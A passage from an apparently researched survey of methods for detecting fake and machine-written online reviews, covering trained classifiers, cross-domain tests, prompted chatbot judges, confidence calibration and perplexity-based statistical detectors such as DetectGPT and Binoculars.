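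DetectAIRev, a more recent dataset, covers many more generators. Agrahari, Kumar and Singh (2025), in *Can You Really Trust That Review?*, built it from about 56,000 human reviews and 179,000 machine-written ones, covering clothing, books, films, hotels and restaurants. Seven language models, including versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, produced the machine-written reviews. Some prompts only asked for a review, while others supplied examples, a human review to imitate or a list of aspects to cover.

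Their classifier, ProtoFewRoBERTa, treats each language model as an author with its own style. In each round of training, it takes eight reviews by each author, computes their embeddings with RoBERTa and averages them into a "prototype". It then measures the squared distance d from a new review's embedding to every prototype and converts the distances into probabilities:

p(author k) = e^(−d_k) / Σ e^(−d_j)

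The classifier compares a review's embedding with a prototype for each kind of author, which is the average embedding of a few reviews by that author. Training moves the embeddings so that reviews end up near their own author's prototype. If a review is at a distance of 1 from the human prototype and 3 from the only other one, the classifier calculates an 88% probability that a person wrote it. When a new language model appears, the developer can average the embeddings of a few of its reviews to make another prototype, without retraining the network.

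ProtoFewRoBERTa reached 98.3% accuracy on DetectAIRev, 98.2% on Salminen and colleagues' reviews and 96.6% on Gambetti and Han's. An ordinary fine-tuned RoBERTa scored 79.3% on DetectAIRev, but the gap probably exaggerates the benefit of prototypes, because the same baseline scored 82.7% on Salminen and colleagues' reviews. Salminen and colleagues had reached about 97% on those reviews with RoBERTa.

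The remaining errors are worrying for honest customers, because they include human reviews that the classifier attributed to a machine. Agrahari and colleagues list several, including "Great value. Worked as expected. Would buy again.", "Gud prodct. Wurks gr8! Thnx." and an ungrammatical review praising a beauty spot in Nepal. They argue that the classifier is not biased against non-standard English, because standardising the spelling in the dataset changed its accuracy only from 98.3% to 97.1%. But a classifier with high overall accuracy can still have a high false positive rate for a small group of writers, and they did not measure that rate separately.

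### Reviews from somewhere else

These figures all come from tests on reviews collected in the same way as the training data. A live site receives reviews of new products, from writers and language models that the developer has never sampled. Cross-domain tests are meant to imitate these conditions.

Schäfer and colleagues had six language models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini and Claude, write 78,724 reviews from short summaries of real Google reviews. The real reviews were all from before 2018, when hardly anyone could have used a language model to write them. The fine-tuned RoBERTa had an F1 score of 99.98% on held-back reviews from this collection, but only 40.6% on film reviews from RAID, a public collection of human and machine-written texts. These scores average the F1 for human texts and the F1 for machine-written ones, so a classifier that labelled everything machine-written would get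 about 33% on a balanced test. A classifier that Schäfer and colleagues trained on news articles labelled all the Google reviews machine-written, even though they had used class weights to make up for a shortage of human texts.

Another of their tests suggests that neither the new generators nor the change from businesses to films was to blame. They gave the same prompts to three language models that had not contributed to the training data, Grok 4, Qwen3 and Phi-4. The classifier scored at least 99.4% on these reviews, and did just as well when the subject was health apps. It also worked on reviews of 20 to 100 words, although its training reviews were mostly longer. All of these tests used the same prompts, but the film reviews used different ones, so the classifier may have learned the style that the original prompts produce, which a fake reviewer could avoid by writing other prompts.

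Agrahari and colleagues also tested ProtoFewRoBERTa on datasets it had not trained on, where it was 88% accurate on a separate set of hotel reviews but only 70% accurate on Salminen and colleagues' Amazon reviews. They report that GPT-3 wrote the fake hotel reviews, so both the subject and the generator resembled the training data. GPT-2, which wrote the fake Amazon reviews, was not among the seven generators in DetectAIRev. Detectors can apparently have trouble with older models as well as newer ones.

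These studies measure the detection of machine writing. In *Data Augmentation for Fake Reviews Detection in Multiple Languages and Multiple Domains*, Liu and Poesio (2025) studied fakes written by people. They trained RoBERTa on DeRev, a set of Amazon book reviews that includes fakes exposed by reporters, and it reached 95.8% accuracy on other reviews from that set. On a different set of Amazon book reviews, its accuracy was 48.2%, slightly worse than chance. This fits the suspicion that a classifier can do well on DeRev by recognising famous authors.

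| Study | Classifier detects | Trained on | Score on similar reviews | Tested on | Score there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schäfer and colleagues | Machine writing | Google reviews | 99.98% (F1) | Health apps, same prompts, new generators | 99.6–100% (F1) |
| Schäfer and colleagues | Machine writing | Google reviews | 99.98% (F1) | Film reviews from RAID | 40.6% (F1) |
| Schäfer and colleagues | Machine writing | Film reviews from RAID | 94.9% (F1) | Google reviews | 59.7% (F1) |
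| Agrahari and colleagues | Machine writing | DetectAIRev | 98.3% (accuracy) | Another set of hotel reviews | 88% (accuracy) |
| Agrahari and colleagues | Machine writing | DetectAIRev | 98.3% (accuracy) | Salminen and colleagues' Amazon reviews | 70% (accuracy) |
| Liu and Poesio | Fakes written by people | DeRev | 95.8% (accuracy) | Other Amazon book reviews | 48.2% (accuracy) |

Liu and Poesio trained and tested one classifier on English Yelp reviews and another on Chinese restaurant reviews from the site Dianping, using labels from each site's own filter. Both were about 73% accurate, but a classifier that never flagged anything would have scored about 67%, because their precision and recall imply that only about a third of the test reviews were fake. The classifiers found 46% of the fake reviews on Yelp and 43% on Dianping.

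This shows that the method performs about the same in two languages if the developer has labelled reviews in each, but not that a classifier trained in English would work in Chinese. Loconte and colleagues cite research in which some verbal signs of deceit carried over from one subject to another within a language, but not from one language to another.

### Attempts to make classifiers travel better

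One remedy is to train on more kinds of reviews. Schäfer and colleagues trained a single classifier on their Google reviews combined with RAID's film reviews, news and Reddit posts, and it scored above 95% on all four. However, developers can only do this for sources they have already collected and labelled.

Liu and Poesio used a language model to enlarge a small set of labelled reviews. They gave the model the first and last sentences of a review, had it write the middle, and gave the new review the same label as the original. Adding these reviews to the training data raised accuracy from 73% to 79% on Yelp and from 73% to 78% on Dianping, and recall rose to about 51% on both. However, they had fine-tuned the Dianping generator on the whole dataset, including the test reviews. Information from these may have leaked into the training data, so the true gain there could be smaller.

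In a second paper, *Exploring the Usage of Knowledge Graphs in Identifying Human and LLM-Generated Fake Reviews*, Liu and Poesio (2025) tried to make machine-written book reviews more realistic. They stored books, reviews and keywords in a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, and gave a Llama model the relevant entries as it wrote. Their detector took a vote between fine-tuned versions of Mistral and Falcon, each with about seven billion weights, and some statistical measures. Its accuracy was 88.5% without the graph entries, 88.8% when the researchers put them in the prompt, and 89.8% when they merged them into the model's input layer.

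They present this as an improvement in detection, but that is unclear. In the abstract, they write that they fine-tuned the detector on the new reviews, but in the description of the experiment, they write that they fine-tuned it only on the original data and then tested it on the new reviews. If the second account is right, the detector never changed, and the higher scores mean that the supposedly more realistic reviews were slightly easier to spot.

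A different approach keeps the classifier from relying on the vocabulary of one type of product. *Enhancing Trust in Online Reviews* (Gupta, Kashyap and Jindal, 2026) describes CORAL, a system that masks wording specific to the products in the training data. Guided by retrieved text, it also generates altered versions of reviews to suit the new type of product, and it needs no labelled reviews of that type. Over twelve cross-domain tests, CORAL improved on strong baselines by an average of 21.74% in accuracy and 24.25% in F1. The resulting scores depend on the baseline and on whether the gains are relative. From an accuracy of 60%, for example, a relative gain of 21.74% leads to 73%, while a gain of 21.74 percentage points leads to 82%.

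### An average of 74%

A single study's result may reflect luck or unusually easy data, so Loconte and colleagues collected 25 years of research on detecting human lies in text. The 289 reports they found described 6,136 models, and they could pool the accuracy of 3,653 of these, tested on 97 datasets. The average was 74.4% (95% confidence interval 71.2% to 77.4%), adjusted to a test with equal numbers of lies and truths. Where one class made up 90% of the data, the models averaged 83.6%, less than the 90% they would have scored by always choosing the larger class.

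More advanced models improved accuracy surprisingly little. Fine-tuned models of the BERT type were 3.5 percentage points more accurate than older statistical methods such as logistic regression, while large language models, which researchers had mostly prompted without fine-tuning, were 1.2 points less accurate than those older methods. Representing text by embeddings instead of hand-picked features added 1.5 points. These estimates compare results from different studies, not models tested on the same reviews. Studies that used different models often used different features too, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

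Models were 4.7 points less accurate when tested on an independent dataset than when tested within one dataset. This drop is much smaller than those in the table above, but it is an average, and the researchers chose which datasets to try. They had tested only 24% of the models on an independent dataset.

Loconte and colleagues note that methods in which trained people code statements by hand reach 70 or 71%. Because such different approaches perform about equally well, they infer a ceiling of 70 to 75% that current research practices are unlikely to raise. They attribute this ceiling to poor ground truth and narrow datasets rather than a fundamental limit, and propose pooling the available data to train one large model of deception.

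There are good reasons to doubt that 75% is the limit for reviews. The figure is an average over thousands of models, many of them simple baselines, so the best could be far more accurate. Only 42% of the reports dealt with fake reviews, and the rest covered courtroom testimony, stories about past experiences and other material. Nearly half of all the models were older statistical ones, and large language models appeared in just 12 of the reports compared. The search for studies ended with 2025, so the much stronger models of 2026 are missing. The classifiers also had only the text to go on, while review sites have a good deal of information about the account. Wrong labels lower the measured accuracy of even a perfect detector.

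Other evidence suggests that 74% is too high. About a quarter of the reports used Ott and colleagues' hotel reviews, which contain confounds. Without such confounds, Soldner and colleagues' classifier reached only 60% on positive phone reviews. A modern classifier might do better, but we can't assume it would reach 74%, let alone 97%.

### Why 97% and 74% can both be right

The 97% and 74% figures do not conflict, because they measure different tasks. Salminen and colleagues' 97% is for telling machine-written reviews from human-written ones. The 74% is for telling human lies from human truths, and Loconte and colleagues deliberately left out studies of machine-written text.

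There is also a mathematical reason why one question can be so much harder. Let F(x) be the probability that a fake review consists of exactly the text x, and N(x) the probability that a genuine one does. On a test with equal numbers of each, no classifier that sees only the text can have an expected accuracy above

best accuracy = ½ + ¼ Σ |F(x) − N(x)|

where the sum covers every possible text. Suppose that 3 in 10,000 paid buyers and 2 in 10,000 honest ones write "Great kettle, boils fast". The best verdict on that text is "fake", and it will be wrong two times in five, however large the model. If the two groups never write the same thing, the sum is 2 and perfect accuracy is possible. If they write every text equally often, the sum is 0 and nothing beats guessing.

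How accurately a classifier can separate fake reviews from genuine ones depends on how much the text of the two groups overlaps. The overlap is very small when the fake reviews were written by GPT-2, because the model's output has consistent patterns. It may be large when they were written by paid buyers who have the product, since these buyers can write what a satisfied customer would write. Better models and more data can bring a classifier closer to the accuracy limit set by this overlap, but they can't raise the limit.

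One of Liu and Poesio's experiments shows what happens when a developer confuses whether a review is fake with whether a machine wrote it. They labelled all the generated reviews as fake, even those based on genuine reviews, and added them to the training data. The test sets still contained only reviews from Yelp and Dianping. Precision rose to about 91% on both sites, but recall, the share of reviews rejected by the sites' own filters that the classifier also caught, fell from 46% to 5% on Yelp and from 43% to 5% on Dianping. The classifier had probably learned to look for machine writing.

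## Asking a general-purpose model for a verdict

A site without labelled reviews can't train a classifier, but it can describe the task to a chatbot and ask for a verdict on each review. To cover a new type of product, the site can add a sentence to the prompt instead of collecting another dataset. It still needs some labelled reviews to check whether the verdicts are accurate.

### From prompt to verdict

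A zero-shot prompt usually defines "fake", includes the review and details such as the star rating and product description, and specifies the answer format. For the enthusiastic review of the unopened kettle, the model might return "fake", a confidence of 85% and a sentence about vague praise. The definition matters because "fake" could mean that a machine wrote the review or that the reviewer never used the kettle.

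A few-shot prompt adds some labelled examples, such as five genuine and five fake kettle reviews. Unlike fine-tuning, this doesn't change the model's weights. The examples affect the answer only as part of the text the model is continuing, so the site has to send them again with every review.

A verdict of "fake" or "genuine" gives the site no threshold to adjust. If the model wrongly flags too many honest customers, the site can only reword the prompt, with no guarantee that this will help. Developers therefore often ask for a confidence level as well, but this number is not a calibrated probability. Calibration means that, for example, 85% of the verdicts given with 85% confidence are right. A chatbot produces "85%" as it produces the rest of its answer, by picking likely tokens, and nothing in that process ties the number to how often the model judges reviews correctly.

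A site can use labelled reviews to measure how often the model's verdicts are correct at a given confidence score. If the model gives 200 verdicts with a score of 85% and 110 are correct, the site should treat that score as 55%. It should repeat the check whenever it changes the model or the prompt. Inflated scores can still help to rank reviews, as long as verdicts with higher scores are correct more often.

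### Fifty reviews of home and kitchen products

Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, gave people and language models the same difficult test. They first studied the writing in 1,000 Amazon customer reviews of home and kitchen products, which averaged 30 words and in many cases contained misspellings. They then had ChatGPT o1 review real products, imitating the customers' mix of lengths, casual wording and mistakes. The test consisted of 25 of the generated reviews and 25 of the Amazon reviews.

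The two groups were not perfectly matched in length. The machine-written reviews averaged 66 words and the Amazon reviews 36, although a few very long reviews may account for much of the gap. Meng and colleagues found no statistically significant difference, but a test with only 25 reviews in each group can easily miss a real difference.

In this test, "fake" meant machine-written. The researchers assumed that people had written the Amazon reviews, so "real" was the correct answer even for any review written by a paid buyer.

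The human judges were 288 adults in the UK, who saw all 50 reviews with the product information. They were right 50.8% of the time. Their average confidence was 67 out of 100, and the more confident participants were no more accurate. Accuracy rose slightly during the session but levelled off at around 51.5%. Younger people did a little better than older ones, and familiarity with language models made no measurable difference.

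Seven leading models then judged the same reviews, without the product photos. Each model saw each review three times, in separate sessions.

| Judge | Amazon reviews called real | Machine-written reviews called fake | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 65.8% | 35.8% | 50.8% | 67% |
| ChatGPT o1 | 100% | 1.3% | 50.0% | 86% |
| Grok 3 | 100% | 0% | 50.0% | 85% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 89.3% | 9.3% | 50.0% | 91% |
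| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 84.0% | 9.3% | 48.0% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 86.7% | 8.0% | 48.0% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38.7% | 30.7% | 38.0% | 80% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 80.0% | 6.7% | 35.6% | 88% |

The published accuracy for Gemma 3 is probably an error, since the other two figures in its row imply about 43%. Either way, no model did better than chance, although their average confidence was about 86%. On average, they identified 9% of the machine-written reviews, a quarter of the share that people identified. ChatGPT o1 had written those reviews, but it called them fake in only one of 75 verdicts, and that single verdict gave it a precision of 100%.

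Repeating the question did not reveal the errors. Grok 3 gave the same answer every time because it called every review real, and ChatGPT o1 was almost as consistent. The other models had consistency scores of about 80%.

### What swayed the models and the people

All seven models called more than half of the reviews real, and six called at least 86% real. Meng and colleagues call this a "veracity bias" and suggest that it comes from training on text written mostly by people, though they did not test this. The bias would reduce accuracy less on a live site, where most reviews are genuine, but the models would still miss nearly all the fakes.

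Leaving aside ChatGPT o1 and Grok 3, which almost never answered "fake", every model also flagged a larger share of the Amazon reviews than of the machine-written ones. DeepSeek-R1 called 54% of the reviews real, which is only a slight bias, but it flagged 61% of the Amazon reviews and 31% of the machine-written ones. A prompt that made these models answer "fake" more often would probably have produced more false alarms without making them better at telling the two apart.

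Length may be part of the reason. Meng and colleagues calculated the rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, between a review's word count and how often the models judged it correctly. It was 0.85 for the Amazon reviews and −0.47 for the machine-written ones, so in both groups the models tended to call longer reviews real. This tendency would have lowered their accuracy, because the machine-written reviews were longer on average.

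People reacted more to the star rating. They tended to call highly rated reviews fake, so they did worse on glowing Amazon reviews (a correlation of −0.72) and better on glowing machine-written ones (0.75). Meng and colleagues call this a "scepticism bias". It offers some protection against praise invented by a seller, but it also leads people to dismiss real praise from happy customers. It offers little protection against invented complaints, which the consumers tested by Fröhnel and colleagues also found especially hard to spot.

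### How far fifty reviews can be trusted

With only 50 reviews, the results could have been quite different for another sample. An approximate 95% confidence interval for an accuracy p measured on n reviews is

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

For an accuracy of 50% on 50 reviews, the 95% confidence interval runs from 36% to 64%. Recruiting more people or running the models more often would not narrow it much, because they would be judging the same reviews. Each correlation is based on only 25 reviews, so the weaker ones could easily be due to chance.

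The reviews also came from one generator, using one set of instructions designed to make them convincing, and the models received one prompt without examples. The paper's subtitle describes fake reviews as "indistinguishable to humans and machines", but the only machines tested were chatbots of March 2025 that had not been trained for the task. Schäfer and colleagues' fine-tuned RoBERTa recognised nearly all the reviews by several newer models, although those reviews were generated with the same prompts as its training data.

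### Fakes written by people

Qu and colleagues tested four later models on the 1,600 Chicago hotel reviews, half of which were fakes written by crowd workers. Each model judged the reviews once with no help and once with a description of patterns the researchers had derived from a word-counting classifier, such as prominent use of place and brand names.

| Model | Patterns supplied | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
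|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | No | 65.1% | 86.0% | 36.1% | 5.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | Yes | 67.8% | 82.7% | 44.9% | 9.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 66.9% | 76.8% | 48.4% | 14.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | 69.6% | 75.3% | 58.4% | 19.1% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | No | 55.1% | 68.0% | 19.4% | 9.1% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | Yes | 59.6% | 76.0% | 28.1% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | 63.9% | 81.0% | 36.3% | 8.5% |
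| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | 66.0% | 80.3% | 42.4% | 10.4% |

Without the patterns, all four models labelled most of the fake reviews genuine, as the models in Meng and colleagues' test had. The four models' average F1 score was 0.48, and Qu and colleagues conclude that the models did no better than random guessing.

That conclusion is too harsh. F1 doesn't count the genuine reviews that a model correctly leaves unflagged. When half the reviews are fake, tossing a coin gives an F1 of about 0.5 and flagging everything gives 0.67, although both have an accuracy of 50%. All four models were more accurate than that. Even Nova Pro's 55.1% is about four standard errors above 50% on a test of 1,600 reviews. GPT-5 mini flagged 289 of the 800 fakes and only 47 of the 800 genuine reviews, a difference that random guessing would almost never produce.

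The chatbots still did far worse than a logistic regression classifier based on simple word counts, which had an F1 of 0.88 on the same reviews. But the classifier had learned from labelled reviews of the same hotels and could exploit quirks such as the word "Chicago", while the chatbots had to rely on what they had already learned about deception. The reviews have been public for over a decade, though, so the chatbots may have seen some of them in training.

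On a site where one review in ten is fake, GPT-5 mini's precision would fall from 86% to 41% at the same error rates, and it would still miss nearly two thirds of the fakes.

### Adding advice to the prompt

Describing the patterns to the models raised accuracy by 2 to 5 percentage points and recall by 6 to 10. Three of the four models also flagged more genuine reviews as fake, so part of the gain in recall came from flagging more reviews overall. The researchers had derived the patterns from the same 1,600 reviews they used to test the models, so the benefit could be smaller on new reviews.

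Qu and colleagues had Haiku 4.5 list signs of fake reviews from its general knowledge, then gave it this list to use. Its accuracy fell from 66.9% without a list to 59.9%, and its false positive rate rose from 15% to 34%. With a list that Haiku wrote after reading 60 labelled reviews, accuracy was 62.7%. A developer who asks a chatbot what fake reviews look like and pastes the answer into the prompt may therefore make the detector worse.

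*Domain Knowledge-Enhanced LLMs for Fraud and Concept Drift Detection* (Şenol, Agrawal and Liu, 2025) reports much larger gains from advice. An LLM read labelled Yelp reviews and helped compile a list of warning signs, including superlatives, buzzwords and a lack of detail. Four chatbots then classified reviews from the same dataset of 15,000 genuine and 5,000 fake reviews.

| Model | Accuracy without the list | Accuracy with the list |
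|---|---|---|
| Claude | 87% | 95% |
| DeepSeek | 56% | 90% |
| ChatGPT | 54% | 56% |
| Llama | 52% | 58% |

Always answering "genuine" would score 75% on the full dataset. ChatGPT and Llama scored well below that even with the list, as did DeepSeek without it. These figures are hard to interpret because Şenol and colleagues do not name the model versions, explain how the Yelp reviews were labelled fake, or report precision and recall. They also write that they supplied the knowledge through "structured prompts or fine-tuning", and fine-tuning could explain a jump from 56% to 90% much better than a list of tips. Some of the tips, such as looking for bursts of five-star reviews, cannot help a model that sees one review at a time.

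### Adding examples to the prompt

Labelled examples seem to help more reliably than general advice. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, tested three models on the Chicago hotel reviews, with up to ten examples in the prompt. They chose the examples at random or used embeddings to find the labelled reviews most similar to the one being judged.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | GPT-4o |
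|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 52.4% | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| Random examples | 59.6% | 57.7% | 68.4% |
| Most similar examples | 62.9% | 64.8% | 74.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 92.3% | 90.3% | Not tested |

The gain from similar examples may not come entirely from the language models. When a review was fake, about seven of the ten examples that the search found for it were also fake, so a program that took a majority vote among them would often have been right. When Miah and colleagues required equal numbers of fake and genuine examples, GPT-4o's accuracy dropped from 74.5% to 71.9%.

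The search worked because the crowd workers' fake reviews resembled one another, as expected from writers given the same task and the same 20 hotels. Fake reviews on actual review sites may be more varied. Adding examples to the prompt improved GPT-4o's performance at first, then made it worse.

Fine-tuning did far better, scoring over 90%. Llama and Gemma are small enough for a site to fine-tune and run itself. A site with a thousand good labels should get better results by training on them than by putting ten in a prompt. Few-shot prompting makes more sense when the site has only a few labels, for instance when it has just discovered a new scheme.

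### Models of 2026

General-purpose models have become much better at recognising machine-written text. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave 72 models the same zero-shot prompt, which asked who wrote a text and, separately, who came up with its ideas. On the first question, GPT-4o (released in 2024) scored 55%, GPT-5.2 (released in 2025) scored 75%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 94%.

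Several 2026 models match Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector trained to identify AI-generated text. In a larger test, Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts and flagged one of 9,687 human-written English texts. Meng and colleagues' finding that chatbots cannot recognise machine writing therefore no longer holds in general. The weakness was in the models of the time, including GPT-4o, rather than in the method of asking a model for a verdict.

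It is less clear how well the new models would do on customer reviews. The texts in the newer study were drawn from essays, news, fiction, peer reviews and similar writing, and averaged 751 words, about 20 times the length of the Amazon reviews in the earlier study. A 36-word kettle review with deliberate spelling mistakes gives a model much less evidence. The models that generate text have also improved since 2025.

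The separate question about ideas matters for customers who give a chatbot notes and ask for clean sentences. Where a person had supplied the ideas and a model had written or polished the prose, Fable 5.2 recognised that a machine was involved in 81% of cases and attributed the ideas to a person in 99%. Some of the texts had barely changed, so a few misses are understandable. A site could use the answer about ideas to be more lenient with customers who only wanted help with their English.

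But a seller can supply ideas too, and a paid buyer who writes without help would pass as human on both counts. Desai and colleagues did not test whether the writers were telling the truth. Stronger models may also be better at spotting lies written by people, but their success at detecting machine writing is not evidence of that. They would still face the same limit as any classifier that sees only the text.

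Models' stated confidence has become more informative, at least on a different task, identifying who wrote a text. When Fable 5.2 guessed an author with a stated confidence of 25% or more, it was right 87% of the time. This shows that stated confidence helps to sort good guesses from bad ones, but not that it is calibrated, because the group includes guesses made with much higher confidence.

### Whether the written reasons explain the verdict

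A chatbot can explain each verdict in plain language, which appeals to moderators and to reviewers who want to know why their review disappeared. But if the model gives its verdict first, the reasons it writes afterward can't have influenced that verdict. Reasons written before the verdict can influence it, but they may still leave out whatever mattered most.

One way to test a stated reason is to remove the thing it refers to and ask again. In 9.5% of its explanations for texts that were entirely human, Claude Opus 5.5 argued that a date in the text showed it to be older than language models. Desai and colleagues tested this reason by changing every year to 2026 in 190 dated documents. At most four of Opus 5.5's 190 verdicts on who wrote the prose changed, and at most four on who had the ideas, no more than when the researchers ran the same prompt again. The dates may have supported the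 verdicts, but the verdicts hardly depended on them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash changed 30 of its verdicts on who had the ideas, so how much a stated reason matters may depend on the model.

Different models also tended to cite the same evidence, much of which matches what researchers know about AI writing. This makes the explanations more credible as descriptions of the text, but it doesn't show what caused any particular verdict, since the models could have learned the same common beliefs about how AI writes.

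Even a reason that does determine the verdict may be a bad one. Miah and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 mentioned specific detail, or the lack of it, in 1,091 of its explanations for the hotel reviews, and 65% of those verdicts were right. They looked more closely at 86 of these explanations. The model had called 67 reviews deceptive because they lacked detail, but 13 of them were genuine. It had called the other 19 truthful because of their detail, but seven were fake. Honest guests often write briefly, and the hotel employees recruited by Li and colleagues had no trouble adding detail when they praised their own hotels.

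Kostin and colleagues give examples of reviews labelled "genuine" in which the same small Llama model treated harmless quirks as signs of a fake. It classified a restaurant review as fake partly because the words "GREAT CORN" looked like a promotional phrase, although the customer had also described a late Monday visit. It also classified a complaint about a repetitive book as fake because it resembled promotional language.

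Asking for reasons has had mixed effects on accuracy. When GPT-4o was given random examples from the hotel reviews, its accuracy fell from 68.4% to 64.2% if it had to justify its verdict afterwards. Asking the smaller models to reason first helped Gemma 2 slightly and hurt Llama 3.1. The effect looks better with 2026 models. Desai and colleagues found that asking for observations before the verdict raised accuracy, with GPT-6.1 Sol gaining more than ten points at recognising human ideas in machine-written prose.

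Explanations can also help people judge reviews themselves. In a study of 220 people by Qu and colleagues, participants detected fake reviews better after seeing descriptions of the underlying patterns than after seeing only the predictive words. Unlike the reasons a chatbot makes up for a single verdict, those descriptions had already been checked against 1,600 labelled reviews.

A model's reason is useful to a moderator who can check it, whether or not it led to the verdict. For example, if the model writes that a review praises a kettle's glass body, the moderator can look at the product page and see that the kettle is steel. The moderator can't look up a reason like "the tone is generic" in the same way.

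## Statistical tests for machine-written text

A language model can help detect machine-written reviews by assigning a probability to each token. A program, rather than the model, then checks whether these probabilities are higher than they usually are for human writing. This method needs no training on labelled reviews, but someone has to choose a threshold. It tests only whether a machine wrote the review, so even a perfect test would miss a fake review written by a person who was paid to praise a product she hadn't used.

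### How predictable a text is

A chatbot writes by picking likely tokens, so its text tends to be more probable, to a language model, than text by a person who has a sticking lid and a short cord to report. The simplest test averages the logarithms of the probabilities:

score = (1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ | earlier words)

Here n is the number of tokens and wᵢ is the i-th token. If four tokens of a machine-written review have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2, their score is −1.0. Four tokens of a customer's review with probabilities 0.5, 0.01, 0.3 and 0.05 score −2.4, and the lower score suggests a human writer. Researchers often reverse the sign and call the result log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the log-perplexity, about 2.7 for the first review and 10.7 for the second.

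There is some evidence for this pattern in reviews. In a 2023 study cited by Schäfer and colleagues, Mitrović, Andreoletti and Ayoub found that people's short restaurant reviews had higher perplexity than ChatGPT's.

However, the score also depends on the subject. *DACTYL* (2025) repeats a well-known example in which somebody asks a chatbot for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The detector scores the answer without the question, so the words look very improbable and the text passes as human. A review such as "Great value. Works as expected." looks machine-written even if a person wrote it, because its words are easy to predict.

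### Comparing a text with its alternatives

*DetectGPT* (Mitchell et al., 2023) proposes a three-step way around the problem that compares a text with slightly different versions of itself.

1. A second language model makes many small rewrites of the review, for example by changing "boils quickly" to "heats quickly".
2. The scoring model computes the log-probability of the original and of every rewrite.
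3. The program subtracts the average for the rewrites from the figure for the original.

d = log p(original) − average of log p(rewrite)

If a model wrote the review, the words are already likely ones, so almost any change makes the text less probable and d is large. If a person wrote it, some changes make the text less probable, but others, such as correcting "its still going", make it more probable.

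DetectGPT is slow, since the scoring model has to process every rewrite. It also works best when the scoring model is the one that wrote the text, which a review site has no way of arranging. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023), by Bao and colleagues, removes the rewriting. It keeps the original words as context and, at each position, looks at the other tokens the model might have put there. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability that such alternatives would have, then

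d = (log p(original) − μ) / σ

The model's ordinary predictions already contain everything needed for μ and σ, so one pass through the text is enough.

Binoculars, which Hans and colleagues introduced in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024), uses two related models. It divides the text's log-perplexity by a quantity called log cross-perplexity:

log cross-perplexity = −(1/n) Σᵢ Σᵥ p₁(v | earlier words) log p₂(v | earlier words)

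B = log-perplexity / log cross-perplexity

The inner sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. It gives the average improbability, under the second model, of a token drawn from the first model's predictions at that point. An unusual subject raises both the numerator and the denominator, so much of its effect cancels out.

In an invented example, a chatbot's text about capybaras has a log-perplexity of 3.0 and a customer's kettle review has 2.8, so perplexity alone makes the customer's review look more machine-written. If their log cross-perplexities are 3.75 and 2.8, the ratios are 0.80 and 1.00, and the chatbot's text correctly looks more machine-written. *Gen-Review* (2025) used a threshold of about 0.85, below which Binoculars classifies a text as machine-written, for a nominal false positive rate of 1%. At that threshold, Binoculars caught every machine-written review in the study,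 but these were reviews of scientific papers, which are much longer than product reviews.

Researchers are still developing variants of these tests. *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2026) also computes how probable the text would be if the model's most likely token stood at each position. *SPADE* (2026) measures how much a text's score changes with the scoring model's temperature, the setting that controls how strongly likely tokens are weighted. All these methods need access to token probabilities, so developers run them on open models such as Falcon, Llama and Qwen rather than on the chatbot that a seller probably used.

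### Why a short review is hard to test

A single token is weak evidence of who wrote it. A test becomes reliable by averaging over many tokens, and a simple model can be used to estimate how many it needs.

Assume that token scores are independent and that machine-written text averages 0.2 standard deviations higher per token. Averaging over n tokens divides the random variation by √n, so the two groups of reviews end up 0.2√n standard deviations apart. With normally distributed averages,

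AUC = Φ(0.2√n / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x. The √2 is there because AUC compares two random reviews, and both of them vary.

| Tokens | Words, roughly | AUC | Machine-written reviews caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 34 | 0.83 | 16% |
| 100 | 75 | 0.92 | 37% |
| 200 | 150 | 0.98 | 69% |
| 450 | 340 | 0.999 | 97% |

The 1,000 Amazon reviews that Meng and colleagues studied averaged 30 words, shorter than the length in the first row. At an AUC of 0.83, a site that tolerated one false alarm per hundred human reviews would miss five of every six machine-written reviews.

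These numbers are illustrative. The gap of 0.2 is invented, and neighbouring tokens are not independent, so a real text is less informative than the model assumes. A better detector would have a larger gap, and would need one of about 0.54 to reach an AUC of 0.995 on 45 tokens. The best commercial detectors seem to reach about that AUC. A site could also pool ten short reviews from one account to get 450 tokens, if it can reasonably assume that they were all written in the same way.

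### Detectors trained on pairs of texts

Companies such as Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.AI sell trained classifiers, which can draw on more than a single measure of a review's predictability. For each human text in their training data, Pangram's developers have a language model write another on the same subject, at about the same length. A customer's 40-word complaint about a kettle, for example, would be paired with a 40-word machine-written complaint about a kettle, so the classifier can't use subject or length to tell them apart. The developers then run the classifier on a large stock of human text, find the texts it wrongly flags as machine-written, generate partners for those and train it again.

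Pairing deals with confounds like "Chicago" in the hotel reviews. A detector trained this way still needs retraining when new generators appear, and outsiders can't inspect it. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) calls GPTZero a black box for this reason.

Classifiers differ greatly in how often they mistake human writing for machine writing. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested two on 20,100 web pages from a control period when almost none should have been machine-written. Pangram 4 flagged two pages, while an openly available model flagged 1,593, or about 8%. The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* describes an even wider spread, in which some detectors classified every human text correctly and others misclassified every one. Testing only on human writing can't show how much machine writing a detector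 catches, since a detector that never flagged anything would get a perfect score.

### What a watermark needs

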